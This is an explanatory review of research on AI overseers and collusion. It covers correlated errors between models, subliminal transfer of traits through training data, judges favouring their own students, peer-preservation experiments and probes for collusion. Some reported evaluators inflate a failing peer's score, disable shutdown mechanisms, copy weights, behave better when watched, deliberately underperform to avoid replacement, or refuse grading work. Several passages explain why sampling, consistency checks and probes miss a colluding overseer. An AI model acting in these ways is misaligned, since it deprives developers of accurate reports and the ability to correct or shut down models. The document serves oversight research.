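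The shared faults appeared at both universities, so common teaching was not the explanation. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of 0 degrees, forgetting that 180 degrees also counts. About half of the faults occurred in at least two programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing may remove individual slips and leave the mistakes caused by the problem's difficulty. The same might happen to an AI's work if the overseer catches its unusual errors and passes the common ones.

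Supporters of N-version programming blamed the result on poor methods. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities had reached the same conclusion. They also denied having said the method doesn't work. Voting among three of their programs cut the failure rate from 0.07% of cases to 0.004%. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about 0.0001%.

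*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Five kinds of agent, running models from several developers, produced 48 programs that passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with an expected 115. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many agents instead calculated the circle through all three, which can be larger. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different kinds of agent, 87 failed on exactly the same cases.

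Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 per million for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. But 10,296 of those 11,844 groups were certain not to fail, because they contained at least two of the 27 programs that had no failures on their own.

The benefit of using different models is clearer in a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), which tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. When five programs from a mixture of models voted, they achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% for five programs from one model. Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest value a program must accept. The malformed username is also an unusual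 input, so separately trained models may be especially likely to overlook it together.

All this overlap can arise even if the programs share nothing but the problem. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* describes how failures coincide when some conditions are harder than others. Suppose half of all false claims are hard to detect, and two overseers each accept 40% of the hard ones and none of the easy ones. Each then accepts 20% of false claims overall. Even if their errors on hard claims are independent, both accept 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8% of false claims, twice the 4% expected if their errors were independent across all false claims. The correlation between their errors is 0.25, close to what Gorbett and colleagues found between models from different families.

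Littlewood also shows that deliberately making systems different could, in theory, give better results than having them fail independently. If one overseer made errors only on the first half of the claims and the other only on the second half, they would never be wrong about the same claim. Littlewood and Miller (1989) argue that different development methods are likely to produce different patterns of failure. A developer could therefore train an overseer specifically on the faults that the trained model tends to miss. This is more direct than choosing another company's model or, as Karnofsky suggests, restarting training from new random weights, and hoping that the resulting overseer happens to catch those faults.

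### Why ordinary error rates don't limit collusion

In these experiments, models judged fixed claims or wrote programs that ran on test cases. No model had anything to gain if another model's mistake went unnoticed. A colluding overseer could be accurate on ordinary work like this and approve a fault only where the trained model needs that approval.

Suppose an overseer reviews 10,000 faulty programs, ten of which would give both models a way into the company's systems. It approves 5% of the others by mistake and all ten of these deliberately. Its overall error rate rises only from 5% to 5.1%. The formula for false agreement is still correct, but it gives the average over all 10,000 programs. For those ten, the trained model vouches for every program and the overseer approves every one, so false agreement is 100%.

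Testing the overseer on a sample would probably not reveal this. If the developer checked the overseer's verdicts on 300 of the programs, chosen at random, the sample would have a 74% chance of including none of the ten. If the sample did include one, the overseer's approval of it would be hard to distinguish from the 15 or so honest misses the developer would expect to find.

A larger sample would be more likely to include the important cases, but the testing needed for very rare failures soon becomes impractical. Butler and Finelli make this point about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, and add that experiments can't justify assuming that separate versions fail independently at such low rates. Collusion is even harder to measure because its rate can differ between testing and use. The trained model can choose when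 to insert a fault, and an overseer that suspects a test can report everything it finds.

The correlation between two models' errors is no better a guide to whether they are colluding. Colluding models could make unrelated errors on ordinary claims, and honest models may make identical errors, as the agents that confused the two circles did.

A colluding overseer can also pass a check for contradictions. If a login program accepts some malformed usernames, the overseer can accept the claim that it rejects them all and reject the opposite claim. Both answers are wrong, but they are consistent. Adding overseers helps only if at least one of them reports the fault. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that an error common to all the judges can't be identified from their scores alone. Ten overseers hiding the same fault could therefore give a faulty program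 the same scores that ten honest overseers would give a sound one.

An overseer from another family might still be less likely to collude, because it may have different goals or be worse at predicting the trained model. Measuring that would require faults that the overseer has some reason to hide, and a way to identify them without relying on either model.

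## Traits passed from one model to another through training data

Two models that start out separate can become more alike if one learns from the other. Developers often train a model on text that another model has written, which is called distillation. The model that supplies the data is called the teacher, and the model that learns from it is called the student. An overseer is a teacher when it writes, labels or scores training examples for the model it oversees, and a student when it learns from that model's outputs.

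Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a student model can acquire a teacher model's trait from data that has no apparent connection with that trait. A developer who removes anything objectionable from the data may therefore still fail to control what passes from one model to the other.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the main experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They first told a teacher model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550. A program discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers and separators. They trained a student model on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without showing it the instruction about cats. Finally, they asked the student for its favourite animal,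 wording the question 50 different ways.

Cloud and colleagues' best-known result came from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Students of a teacher that favoured owls mentioned owls over 60% of the time, against a baseline of about 12%, according to Particle.news's *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. Preferences for trees also passed to students, and the data could be code or written reasoning instead of numbers. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes the most worrying case, in which a misaligned teacher's written reasoning made the student misaligned too. Open models showed the effect less reliably. Cloud and colleagues found it for only four animals with Qwen2.5-7B, and Nief and colleagues didn't find it at all in Llama 3.1.

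Nief and colleagues consider the effect a fragile by-product of LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and learns a small set of additions to them. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the text around the question. One Qwen student, whose training examples all began with Qwen's standard introduction, mentioned wolves 50% of the time when the question began the same way. Without the introduction, it mentioned them 13% of the time, compared with 9% before training.

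Lawrence Feng's *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (2026) disputes part of this. Feng chose a suitable learning rate for each setting, used up to a million examples, and found that training all the weights also passed on the preference. The effect can therefore occur without LoRA, though it may then need far more data.

### Why starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain these results. Madl (2026) gives a version of the derivation in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On a given input, this changes the teacher's output by about *J*Δ, where *J* lists how strongly the output responds to each weight. Since the student still has the original weights, its output differs from the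 teacher's by about *J*Δ.

Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, closes such a gap by moving each weight in proportion to the gap and to the weight's influence on the output. The student's step is therefore η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. To see whether this step points the same way as the teacher's change, multiply the two together weight by weight and add up the results:

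agreement = Δ · η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = η(*J*Δ)²

Because a square can't be negative, the student moves towards the teacher, or stays where it is if the teacher's output on that input hasn't changed.

For example, suppose a network has two weights. Training the teacher to like owls raises the first weight by 3 small units and the second by 1. When the network writes numbers, its output rises by 1 for each unit of the first weight and falls by 2 for each unit of the second, so the teacher's output is 3 − 2 = 1 higher than the student's. With η at 0.1, the student raises its first weight by 0.1 and lowers its second by 0.2. The student's second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the agreement between the two models' changes is 3 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.1, which is positive.

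If the teacher learned to like owls in a single step of gradient descent, the figures 3 and 1 also show how strongly each weight affects the teacher's liking for owls. The student's liking for owls must then rise too, even though the student was only learning to match numbers.

The proof assumes that the two models start from identical weights, that both changes are small, and that the student learns by matching the teacher's outputs. If the starting weights differ, the student has its own *J*, and the gap between the two models' outputs also reflects every other difference between them. The agreement is then no longer a square and can be negative. As Madl points out, the theorem also shows only that transfer can happen, not how much to expect.

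Real experiments depart from these assumptions. Students take thousands of steps and see only the numbers the teacher wrote. In many experiments the teacher's weights never change, because the researchers give it the trait with an instruction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation for that case. They found that an instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a roughly constant direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activity in much the same direction. When they removed that shift while the teacher was writing its numbers, the student acquired almost no preference for cats.

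The direction for a trait differs from one model to another. Blank and colleagues shifted an OLMo model's activity in its own direction for each of ten traits. This made OLMo worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen model wrote with the same traits. They concluded that subliminal learning doesn't work between different models.

### Students with a different base model

Cloud and colleagues also found no transfer between models with independent starting weights, and for about a year most researchers treated this as a firm limit. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (August 2026) still argued that shared starting weights are required, because the student must have the same internal structures that turned the teacher's preference into a pattern of numbers.

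Two months later, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the limit isn't absolute. They used small open models, mostly from the Pythia family, whose starting weights and training data order they could vary separately. They gave teachers a favourite animal and trained students on numbers the teachers generated, under many settings. Control students learned from numbers generated by a teacher with no such preference. The table gives the share of students that were more likely to name the animal than every control student. For those students, it also gives how much more likely the typical one was to name the animal than its own control.

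| Teacher and student | Share above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

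Transfer occurred in every row far more often than chance would explain. When both the starting weights and the data order differed, 5,010 students beat every control, whereas chance would rarely produce more than about 590. But the gains were usually small. Changing only the starting weights cut the median gain from 35.3 points to 1.9, which somewhat supports Karnofsky's suggestion to train overseers from new random weights.

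But a developer couldn't count on the gain being small, since the largest between models with different starting weights and data order was 61.1 points. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability, which a developer might notice. In OLMo models, the training did little damage of this kind, and the median gain was still 2.5 points, down from 9.6, when the starting weights and training text both differed.

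Part of the signal is how often each number appears. A teacher with a favourite animal writes certain numbers more often than usual. Tang and colleagues generated random numbers with the same frequencies and trained students on them. Pythia students acquired 40% to 92% of the preference they would have acquired from the teacher's real sequences, and OLMo students acquired 5% to 36%. Earlier studies had found that shuffling a teacher's numbers, which keeps their frequencies unchanged, removed most of the effect, so the importance of frequency seems to vary between models.

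### Routes that a different base leaves open

Besides learning from a teacher's finished text, a student model can learn to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next word. Tang and colleagues tested a common version, in which the student writes ordinary text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the teacher passed on more of the preference than a teacher with the same base model as the student did.

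The data in that experiment revealed more about the teacher's preference than a list of numbers would, because it included the probability the teacher gave to the word "bear" even where the text never mentioned one. In a related test, Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the comparison between teacher and student, and almost nothing passed from one Pythia model to a larger one. But leaving words out doesn't always prevent transfer. When Madl removed a company's name from the comparison, students still came to give that name a probability of 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times the original figure. The preference passed through words that the models represent in a similar way, and it didn't depend on shared starting weights.

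Normal-looking text can also carry traits from one model family to another. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports transferring favourable views of Catholicism, New York City and Stalin this way.

A model can also acquire a trait through the selection of training examples that someone else wrote. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, took pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. They measured how much an instruction such as "you love owls" strengthened a teacher model's preference for the better answer, and kept the pairs with the largest increase. Student models trained on those pairs acquired the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used the same method to select data for flattery and for misalignment, and reports that the effects carried over to different student models. An overseer that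 chooses a model's training examples could pass on traits in the same way, whether or not it intends to.

Different starting weights therefore weaken the transfer of patterns that only a near-copy of the source model would process in the same way, but they protect much less against patterns whose meaning other models share.

### When the overseer supplies only scores

Most overseers judge work the trained model has written rather than writing its training data, which leaves much less room for a hidden signal. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a signal could still get through. A Qwen student model with no special preference wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A second copy, acting as judge, compared how probable it found each sequence with and without an instruction to love cats. It labelled the sequence whose probability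 rose most with the instruction as best, and the one whose probability rose least as worst. Each label carried one bit of information. Training on these labels made the student favour cats more, and reversing the labels made it favour them less. The result was similar for lions and weaker for pandas.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested judges from other model families, which Magistrali and colleagues had left for later work. The students, small Llama and Qwen models, wrote invented words or numbers. A judge with a favourite animal scored each text by how probable the judge found it, and the students trained only on those scores. Kim and Choi compared each student with a matching student whose judge preferred a different animal. In 17 of 46 combinations of student, judge, type of text and animals, the student's preference shifted clearly towards its own judge's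 animal.

The shifts were small, changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7% on average, and few altered the answers students gave. Some less harmless traits also passed between models. When a Qwen judge valued harshness, its Qwen student's descriptions of itself became harsher, though the student's choices changed by no more than one percentage point.

Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any combination with a judge from the other family. They also detected none with larger judges, including those from the student's own family. These judges' preferences did affect their scores, but the preferences raised the scores of different strings, which did little to move the student towards the preferred animal. An overseer with different weights may therefore prevent this transfer, or at least reduce it below what the experiment could detect. It's unclear how much an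 ordinary overseer would pass on in the first place, because ordinary overseers usually grade the quality of an answer instead of reporting how probable they find the text.

### Judges that favour their own students

Training data can also compromise an overseer without changing the overseer at all. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied judges that grade a student whose training data came from the judge itself or from a related model. Preference leakage is their name for the inflated scores that such students receive. It differs from self-preference in that the judge has written none of the answers it is grading. They define three ways in which the data's author and the judge can be related:

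- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because a developer made it by training the other further, or by training a model on the other's outputs.
- They belong to the same model family.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained one copy of Mistral-7B and one copy of Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the trained copies against each other on two public sets of questions.

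The leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher judges than when the rival model does. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges, but only 40% of the time when Gemini judges. The average is 50%, and 60% is a fifth higher than that, so the figure for GPT-4o's student is 20%. The figure for Gemini's student is also 20%, so the pair's leakage score, which is the average of the two, is 20%.

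The score between GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% for Mistral students and 27.9% for Qwen students. The score between Llama and Gemini was 16.4% and 21.9%. The score between GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero, which could mean either that neither judge was biased or that both favored the same style, because the score only measures differences between two judges.

Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the author of the data, using Mistral students and judges from the GPT and Gemini families:

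| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a Mistral model trained on data from GPT-4o or Gemini wrote the training data for a fresh Mistral model. As judges, GPT-4o and Gemini favoured the second model almost as much as the first, although they had written none of its data. Belonging to the same model family had much less effect. A developer checking for this bias would learn more from the history of a model's training data than from its name.

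The judges don't seem to have recognised their students' work. When Li and colleagues showed them one answer at a time and asked whether it came from their student, they were right 41% to 53% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. A small classifier trained to tell the three students' answers apart was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers did differ in consistent ways. Style accounted for part of the bias, since having another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style roughly halved the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini, from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as maths problems, and larger on writing and programming, the category that includes the login program.

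### Keeping an overseer separate

Suppose a developer buys an overseer from another company to review the login program. To save money, the developer also uses the overseer to write sample programs for the trained model to learn from. The two models have different weights, base models and developers, but the trained model now writes code in the overseer's style, and the overseer may overrate it for that reason. If the sample programs mishandle malformed usernames, the trained model may also learn that fault from the overseer, which was supposed to catch it.

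Having the overseer only label the trained model's answers seems safer. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the leakage score fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the large models chose between pairs of answers instead of writing answers for the student to copy. Such choices are a form of the AI-written preference labels that Constitutional AI made popular. Replacing some of the related data with data from people or other models also helped, in proportion to the amount replaced, but no amount of related data was small enough to be clearly harmless.

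The risk may be greater when the overseer learns from the model it oversees. A developer might train the overseer on the model's past work so that it learns the model's habits, much as the verifier in Kirchner and colleagues' game learned from the prover's solutions. If the two share a base model and the overseen model has a hidden goal, the overseer could pick up some of that goal from work that looks ordinary, and a shared goal is the simplest route to collusion. This is an extrapolation. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that the traits they chose, such as favourite animals and trees, were simple, and that it is unclear how more complex traits would pass between models.

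Inspecting the data can't rule out such transfer, since the researchers in these experiments had already removed every visible reference to the trait. Records of which model wrote, selected or labelled each part of the data would be more useful, because they would let a developer choose an overseer that did none of this work. If no such overseer exists, the developer can reduce the overseer's bias towards the model it helped train. Li and colleagues collected human comparisons between answers from GPT-4's students and answers from other models. GPT-4 wrongly preferred its student's answer more often than it wrongly preferred the other model's, with a difference of 17.8 percentage points between the two error rates. Adjusting GPT-4's scores using a separate set of examples cut the difference to 7.3 points, while asking it to avoid bias made no improvement.

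An overseer can also be given examples of the trained model's work in its prompt instead of being trained on them. Li and colleagues found no sign of leakage (a score of −2.7%) when they put four of a large model's answers in the student's prompt instead of training the student on thousands. If the same holds for overseers, a developer could show an overseer examples of the trained model's work at the start of each review and delete them afterwards, without changing the overseer's weights.

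## Evaluators that protect models built by other developers

An overseer that had no part in training a model may still be reluctant to fail it. Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026), of UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, report in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* that all eight models they tested sometimes acted to protect another AI model from shutdown without being asked, which they call peer-preservation. The eight models came from six developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, so the tendency isn't limited to one company's training. If it carried over to real oversight, an overseer might judge another developer's model too leniently even if the two shared no weights, data or plan.

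### Marking a peer that is about to fail

In the scenario closest to oversight, set at a fictional company called OpenBrain, an evaluator model marks 20 answers by a peer model against a benchmark. The company retires the peer if its score falls below a threshold. The researchers chose answers that should fail, so an honest evaluator has to report a score that leads to the peer's shutdown.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, describes three versions of this task. In one, the answers concern maths, science and general facts, and in another, word associations. In the third, they are supposedly harmful, though the researchers substituted harmless text about the colour red. In a separate scenario, the evaluator summarises a year of financial data for the peer and grades it from A to C. The data show steady losses, so the company's guidelines require a C, which again triggers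 a shutdown.

Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, quotes Dawn Song, who led the research, as saying that the prompt didn't mention protecting the peer. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) adds that the researchers offered no incentive to do so. However, the evaluator did know how well it and the peer had worked together. A company file recorded this history and summed it up as a trust score out of 10 (9.5 for a good peer, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one). In some runs the evaluator's instructions repeated this information, and in others the evaluator found it only in a summary of its own memories.

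Evaluators also make marking mistakes, so the rates for inflated scores are differences from a baseline. For example, if an evaluator passed failing answers in 10% of baseline runs and 35% of runs with a trusted peer, the rate would be 25 percentage points. The models also disabled shutdown mechanisms, copied weights to other servers and behaved better when they thought people were monitoring them. The most striking figures, such as 99.7% for Gemini 3 Flash, are for those behaviours, not scoring.

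The replication covered five of the eight models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and type of peer. The evaluators favoured their peers at every trust score, and mostly favoured them more as the score rose. Across the behaviours tested, the rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but Gemini 3 Flash's differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got results that differed from their published ones when they reran Gemini 3 Flash in their own unchanged setup. The replicators suspect that Google had changed the model in the meantime. The direction of the effect therefore looks fairly secure, but its size still looks uncertain.

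Some evaluators seem to have protected their peers deliberately. *Where Control Breaks in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a trade publication from SSON, quotes reasoning in which Gemini 3 Pro planned to "interpret several borderline or incorrect answers as 'Correct'" so that its peer would survive. This is close to collusion, because the evaluator recognised failures and passed them. But it had no agreement with the peer, and it was covering for poor work, which is less serious than covering for an attack on the company.

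Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly instead. It called the shutdown unethical and argued that the peer deserved an appeal first. A refusal leaves the developer without a score, but at least they know the check didn't happen.

Other models may not protect their peers at all. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang gave GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 shutdown decisions about themselves or a peer. The models showed three patterns: strategically overriding the instructions, refusing on moral grounds, and complying fully.

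### Copies, relatives and strangers

The good, neutral and bad peers differ in their record of working with the evaluator. The conditions don't vary whether the peer is a copy or relative of the evaluator or another developer's model, so comparing them can't show which of these an evaluator protects most. In SSON, the Gemini models call the peer "Agent Gemini 2" in their reasoning, so at least some peers appear to have belonged to the evaluator's own family.

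Models from six developers all protect peers, but this finding does not show whether they protect copies of themselves much more than models from other developers. That is a serious gap in the evidence for separate training. If they do favor copies, a developer could reduce the problem by buying an overseer from another company. But the new overseer would behave much like the old one if evaluators protect any peer they have information about.

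An experiment could fill the gap by holding the trust score fixed and changing only the peer's name and developer. But because the researchers supply the peer's answers, this would test how an evaluator responds to being *told* that the peer is related to it. In Kundu and colleagues' games, most models cooperated more as the stated similarity rose, which suggests that such a statement can matter a great deal. To test the effect of actual relatedness, the researchers would need answers that each model had written itself, with the names removed.

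*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 142 scenarios, provides some evidence on whom models protect. A simulated person gave an AI agent a decision that affected the agent itself, such as whether to accept a shutdown, and the researchers checked what the agent did with its tools. Fifteen models from six developers put their own continuation first in 26% of episodes.

In one of their comparisons, which is close to oversight, an agent labelled transcripts as deceptive or honest to train a probe that would detect deception. The agent mislabelled 21% of deceptive transcripts when the probe was going to monitor the agent itself, and 7% when it was going to monitor another agent or a human employee. The agent was more lenient when its own interests were at stake, but showed no sign of favouring another AI over a person.

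The replication of Potter and colleagues' work replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and kept the history of the relationship the same. Across four models, misbehaviour on behalf of the human didn't differ significantly from misbehaviour on behalf of the AI. With 50 runs per condition, the test could have missed a modest difference, but the result counts against the idea that AI models are especially loyal to one another.

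### Why an evaluator might protect a peer

The researchers suggested that the models may have either a general reluctance to harm other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity" (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026, *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*). They also considered role-play and patterns learned from training data as explanations. Song told Kahn that her team doesn't know which explanation is right.

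Human writing is a plausible source of this protectiveness. People often shield colleagues from bad reviews, as the French foremen in Tirole's examples do, especially colleagues they trust. A model trained on their writing might do the same for both human and AI colleagues. This would explain why protection rises with the trust score and why human employees receive about as much protection as models do. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports a sceptical version of this explanation, in which apparent loyalty is only statistical mimicry of human social behaviour.

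A reluctance to cause harm would explain some of the results better than loyalty to a colleague. Evaluators also protected peers that had been uncooperative, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harm as its reason for refusing. Developers train models not to hurt people, and the models may extend this to other AIs. To find where the behaviour originates, the replication tested OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose developer publishes its intermediate versions. The combined rate of misbehaviour was 16.3% after the model had learned from example answers, 17.5% after it had learned from comparisons between answers, and 15.1% in the final version. The later stages therefore didn't create the tendency in that model and could only change its form. The first stage might already have included enough safety training to produce it.

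Some apparent protection is unrelated to harm to an agent. In one of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, agents resisted a cost cut in 51% of episodes when the cut would remove the agent itself, and in 64% when it would remove an ordinary tool. An agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. An evaluator might similarly inflate a peer's score because it expects the company's work to suffer without that peer.

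The scenarios may also invite role-play. A model that reads about a trusted colleague, a failing score and an imminent shutdown might continue the story as fiction usually does. Yang's results show how much such details can matter. When the scenario included a peer, the rate of protecting *itself* rose from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. A few weeks before the Berkeley study, Google DeepMind reported that models hardly ever schemed to preserve themselves once researchers removed language stressing the importance of the assigned goal. Song replied that her prompts contained no such language, but a story can suggest a role without stressing any goal.

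Zhang and colleagues found that telling agents they were being evaluated lowered the rate of self-preservation only from 68% to 60%. Two of the three models whose reasoning they could read called almost every episode a test and misbehaved anyway. Models that protect themselves or others only as role-play might be expected to stop when they know they are in a test, so these results count somewhat against that explanation. They don't rule it out, because a model can keep playing a role when it knows the situation isn't real. And a model playing a disloyal evaluator in a real company would still report a false score.

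The most worrying explanation is that AI systems share a goal, such as wanting all AIs to earn high reward, a possibility Karnofsky considered. An evaluator with such a goal would protect even an unhelpful peer, as these evaluators did. But it should also protect an AI more than it protects a person, and neither the replication nor the transcript-labelling comparison found that. For the models tested so far, habits learned from people and an overly broad reluctance to cause harm seem more likely explanations.

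Critics also object to the vocabulary. Peter Wallich, a researcher at the Constellation Institute, said that "models are just doing weird things" and that people should try to understand this better. One reader of the replication found its results very hard to interpret without the full transcripts. In response to doubts about the mechanism, Song said that companies need to monitor their models' reasoning regardless.

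That is reasonable advice for detecting inflated scores, but preventing them depends on why the evaluator inflates them. If it is reluctant to cause harm, the simplest approach is to separate the score from its consequence. A developer could avoid telling the evaluator what will happen to a model that fails, or could promise to store the model instead of deleting it. When Zhang and colleagues changed the threat to an agent from permanent deletion to restricted use, the share of episodes in which it successfully resisted fell from 24% to 12%. Whether a milder threat to a *peer* has the same effect has not been tested. An evaluator that shares a goal with the model might inflate scores even without a threat, because it could have other reasons to keep a misaligned model in use.

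### An instruction or a decision

A false score alone doesn't reveal why the evaluator gave it. Written reasoning helps when the evaluator states its purpose, as Gemini 3 Pro did, but a model may leave its purpose out. Researchers have therefore tried to detect collusion with probes that read a network's internal activity. Most tested whether their probes could distinguish agents instructed to collude from agents that weren't. A probe can pass that test by detecting the instruction, even if it can't tell whether the agent decided to follow it.

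*What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, published in November 2026, added agents that were told to collude but refused. In its main task, three to eight copies of Qwen3-14B discuss a decision for four rounds and then vote between two options, one of which the evidence supports. Some agents receive a private instruction to steer the group towards the other option without anyone noticing. The refusing agents receive the same instruction, plus a sentence saying that they have decided not to follow it. In a second task, agents review a change to a program that contains a hidden flaw, such as a missing access check, and the colluders try to get the change approved.

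Two published detectors couldn't tell colluders from refusers. One scored 0.46, about the same as guessing. A reconstruction of the other flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. The reconstruction also flagged 76% of agents that had a private channel but used it honestly, compared with 19% of ordinary agents.

The paper then trained two probes of its own. The first learned to separate colluders from refusers and several kinds of honest agents. The second learned only from agents that had all received the same prompt, which left the choice to them. Of these, 1,802 joined the scheme and 560 refused. To find out how much each probe relied on the instruction, the researchers fed the agents' messages through the network again with the instruction and private conversation removed:

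| Comparison | Probe trained on instructed agents | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, full text | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents with the same prompt that joined or refused | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The first probe, which relied mostly on the instruction, also flagged 59% of the cases in which colluders received the instruction but never acted on it. The second probe kept more of its accuracy without the instruction, so the network's activity contains some trace of the decision. But the best version of this probe caught only 45% of attempts to collude when set to raise a false alarm in 1% of honest discussions, and training it on more examples didn't help.

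A test without any instruction gave a more hopeful result. The researchers trained the goal of colluding into some agents' weights, and the first probe distinguished these agents from honestly trained ones with a score of 0.995. Its alarm was still unreliable, because at the threshold set on instructed agents it flagged every discussion with colluders but also 21% of those with honestly trained agents. The second probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the discussions with colluders. Either probe might also have detected some trace of the training text instead of a goal.

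Peer-preservation is harder to detect this way because nobody instructs or deliberately trains the models to collude. The paper's probe did no better than chance on recorded conversations in which agents had begun to collude without being told to. A simple classifier that counted words scored 0.89, because those agents discussed their plans openly. An evaluator that raises a mark without discussing its plan would give such a classifier much less evidence.

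The paper's comparisons suggest how to study inflated scores. Researchers could give every evaluator the same files and answers, then train a probe to separate the evaluators that passed the peer from those that failed it. A probe trained instead on evaluators that had read about the shutdown and others that hadn't would probably learn to detect that difference. Using the same files would avoid this problem, although honest marking mistakes would still be mixed in with deliberate ones.

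Changing the consequence of a low score would help to distinguish protection from carelessness. Suppose a peer model answers 12 of 20 questions correctly and needs 15 to avoid being shut down. An honest evaluator that accepts each wrong answer with a 10% probability, and never rejects a right one, would accept at least three of the eight wrong answers about 4% of the time. If the evaluator passes the peer in 4% of runs when a low score has no consequence, but in 40% when it leads to a shutdown, carelessness can't explain the difference. A flattering trust score can't explain it either, provided the evaluator sees the same one in both conditions.

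Zhang and colleagues made this kind of comparison with agents taking a short knowledge test. The agents deliberately answered wrongly in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when it would not. A developer could run the same test on an overseer, using copies, related models and other developers' models as the peers. The test would show whether the overseer's verdict depends on what happens to the model, but not whether the overseer acts from sympathy, a learned habit or a goal of its own.
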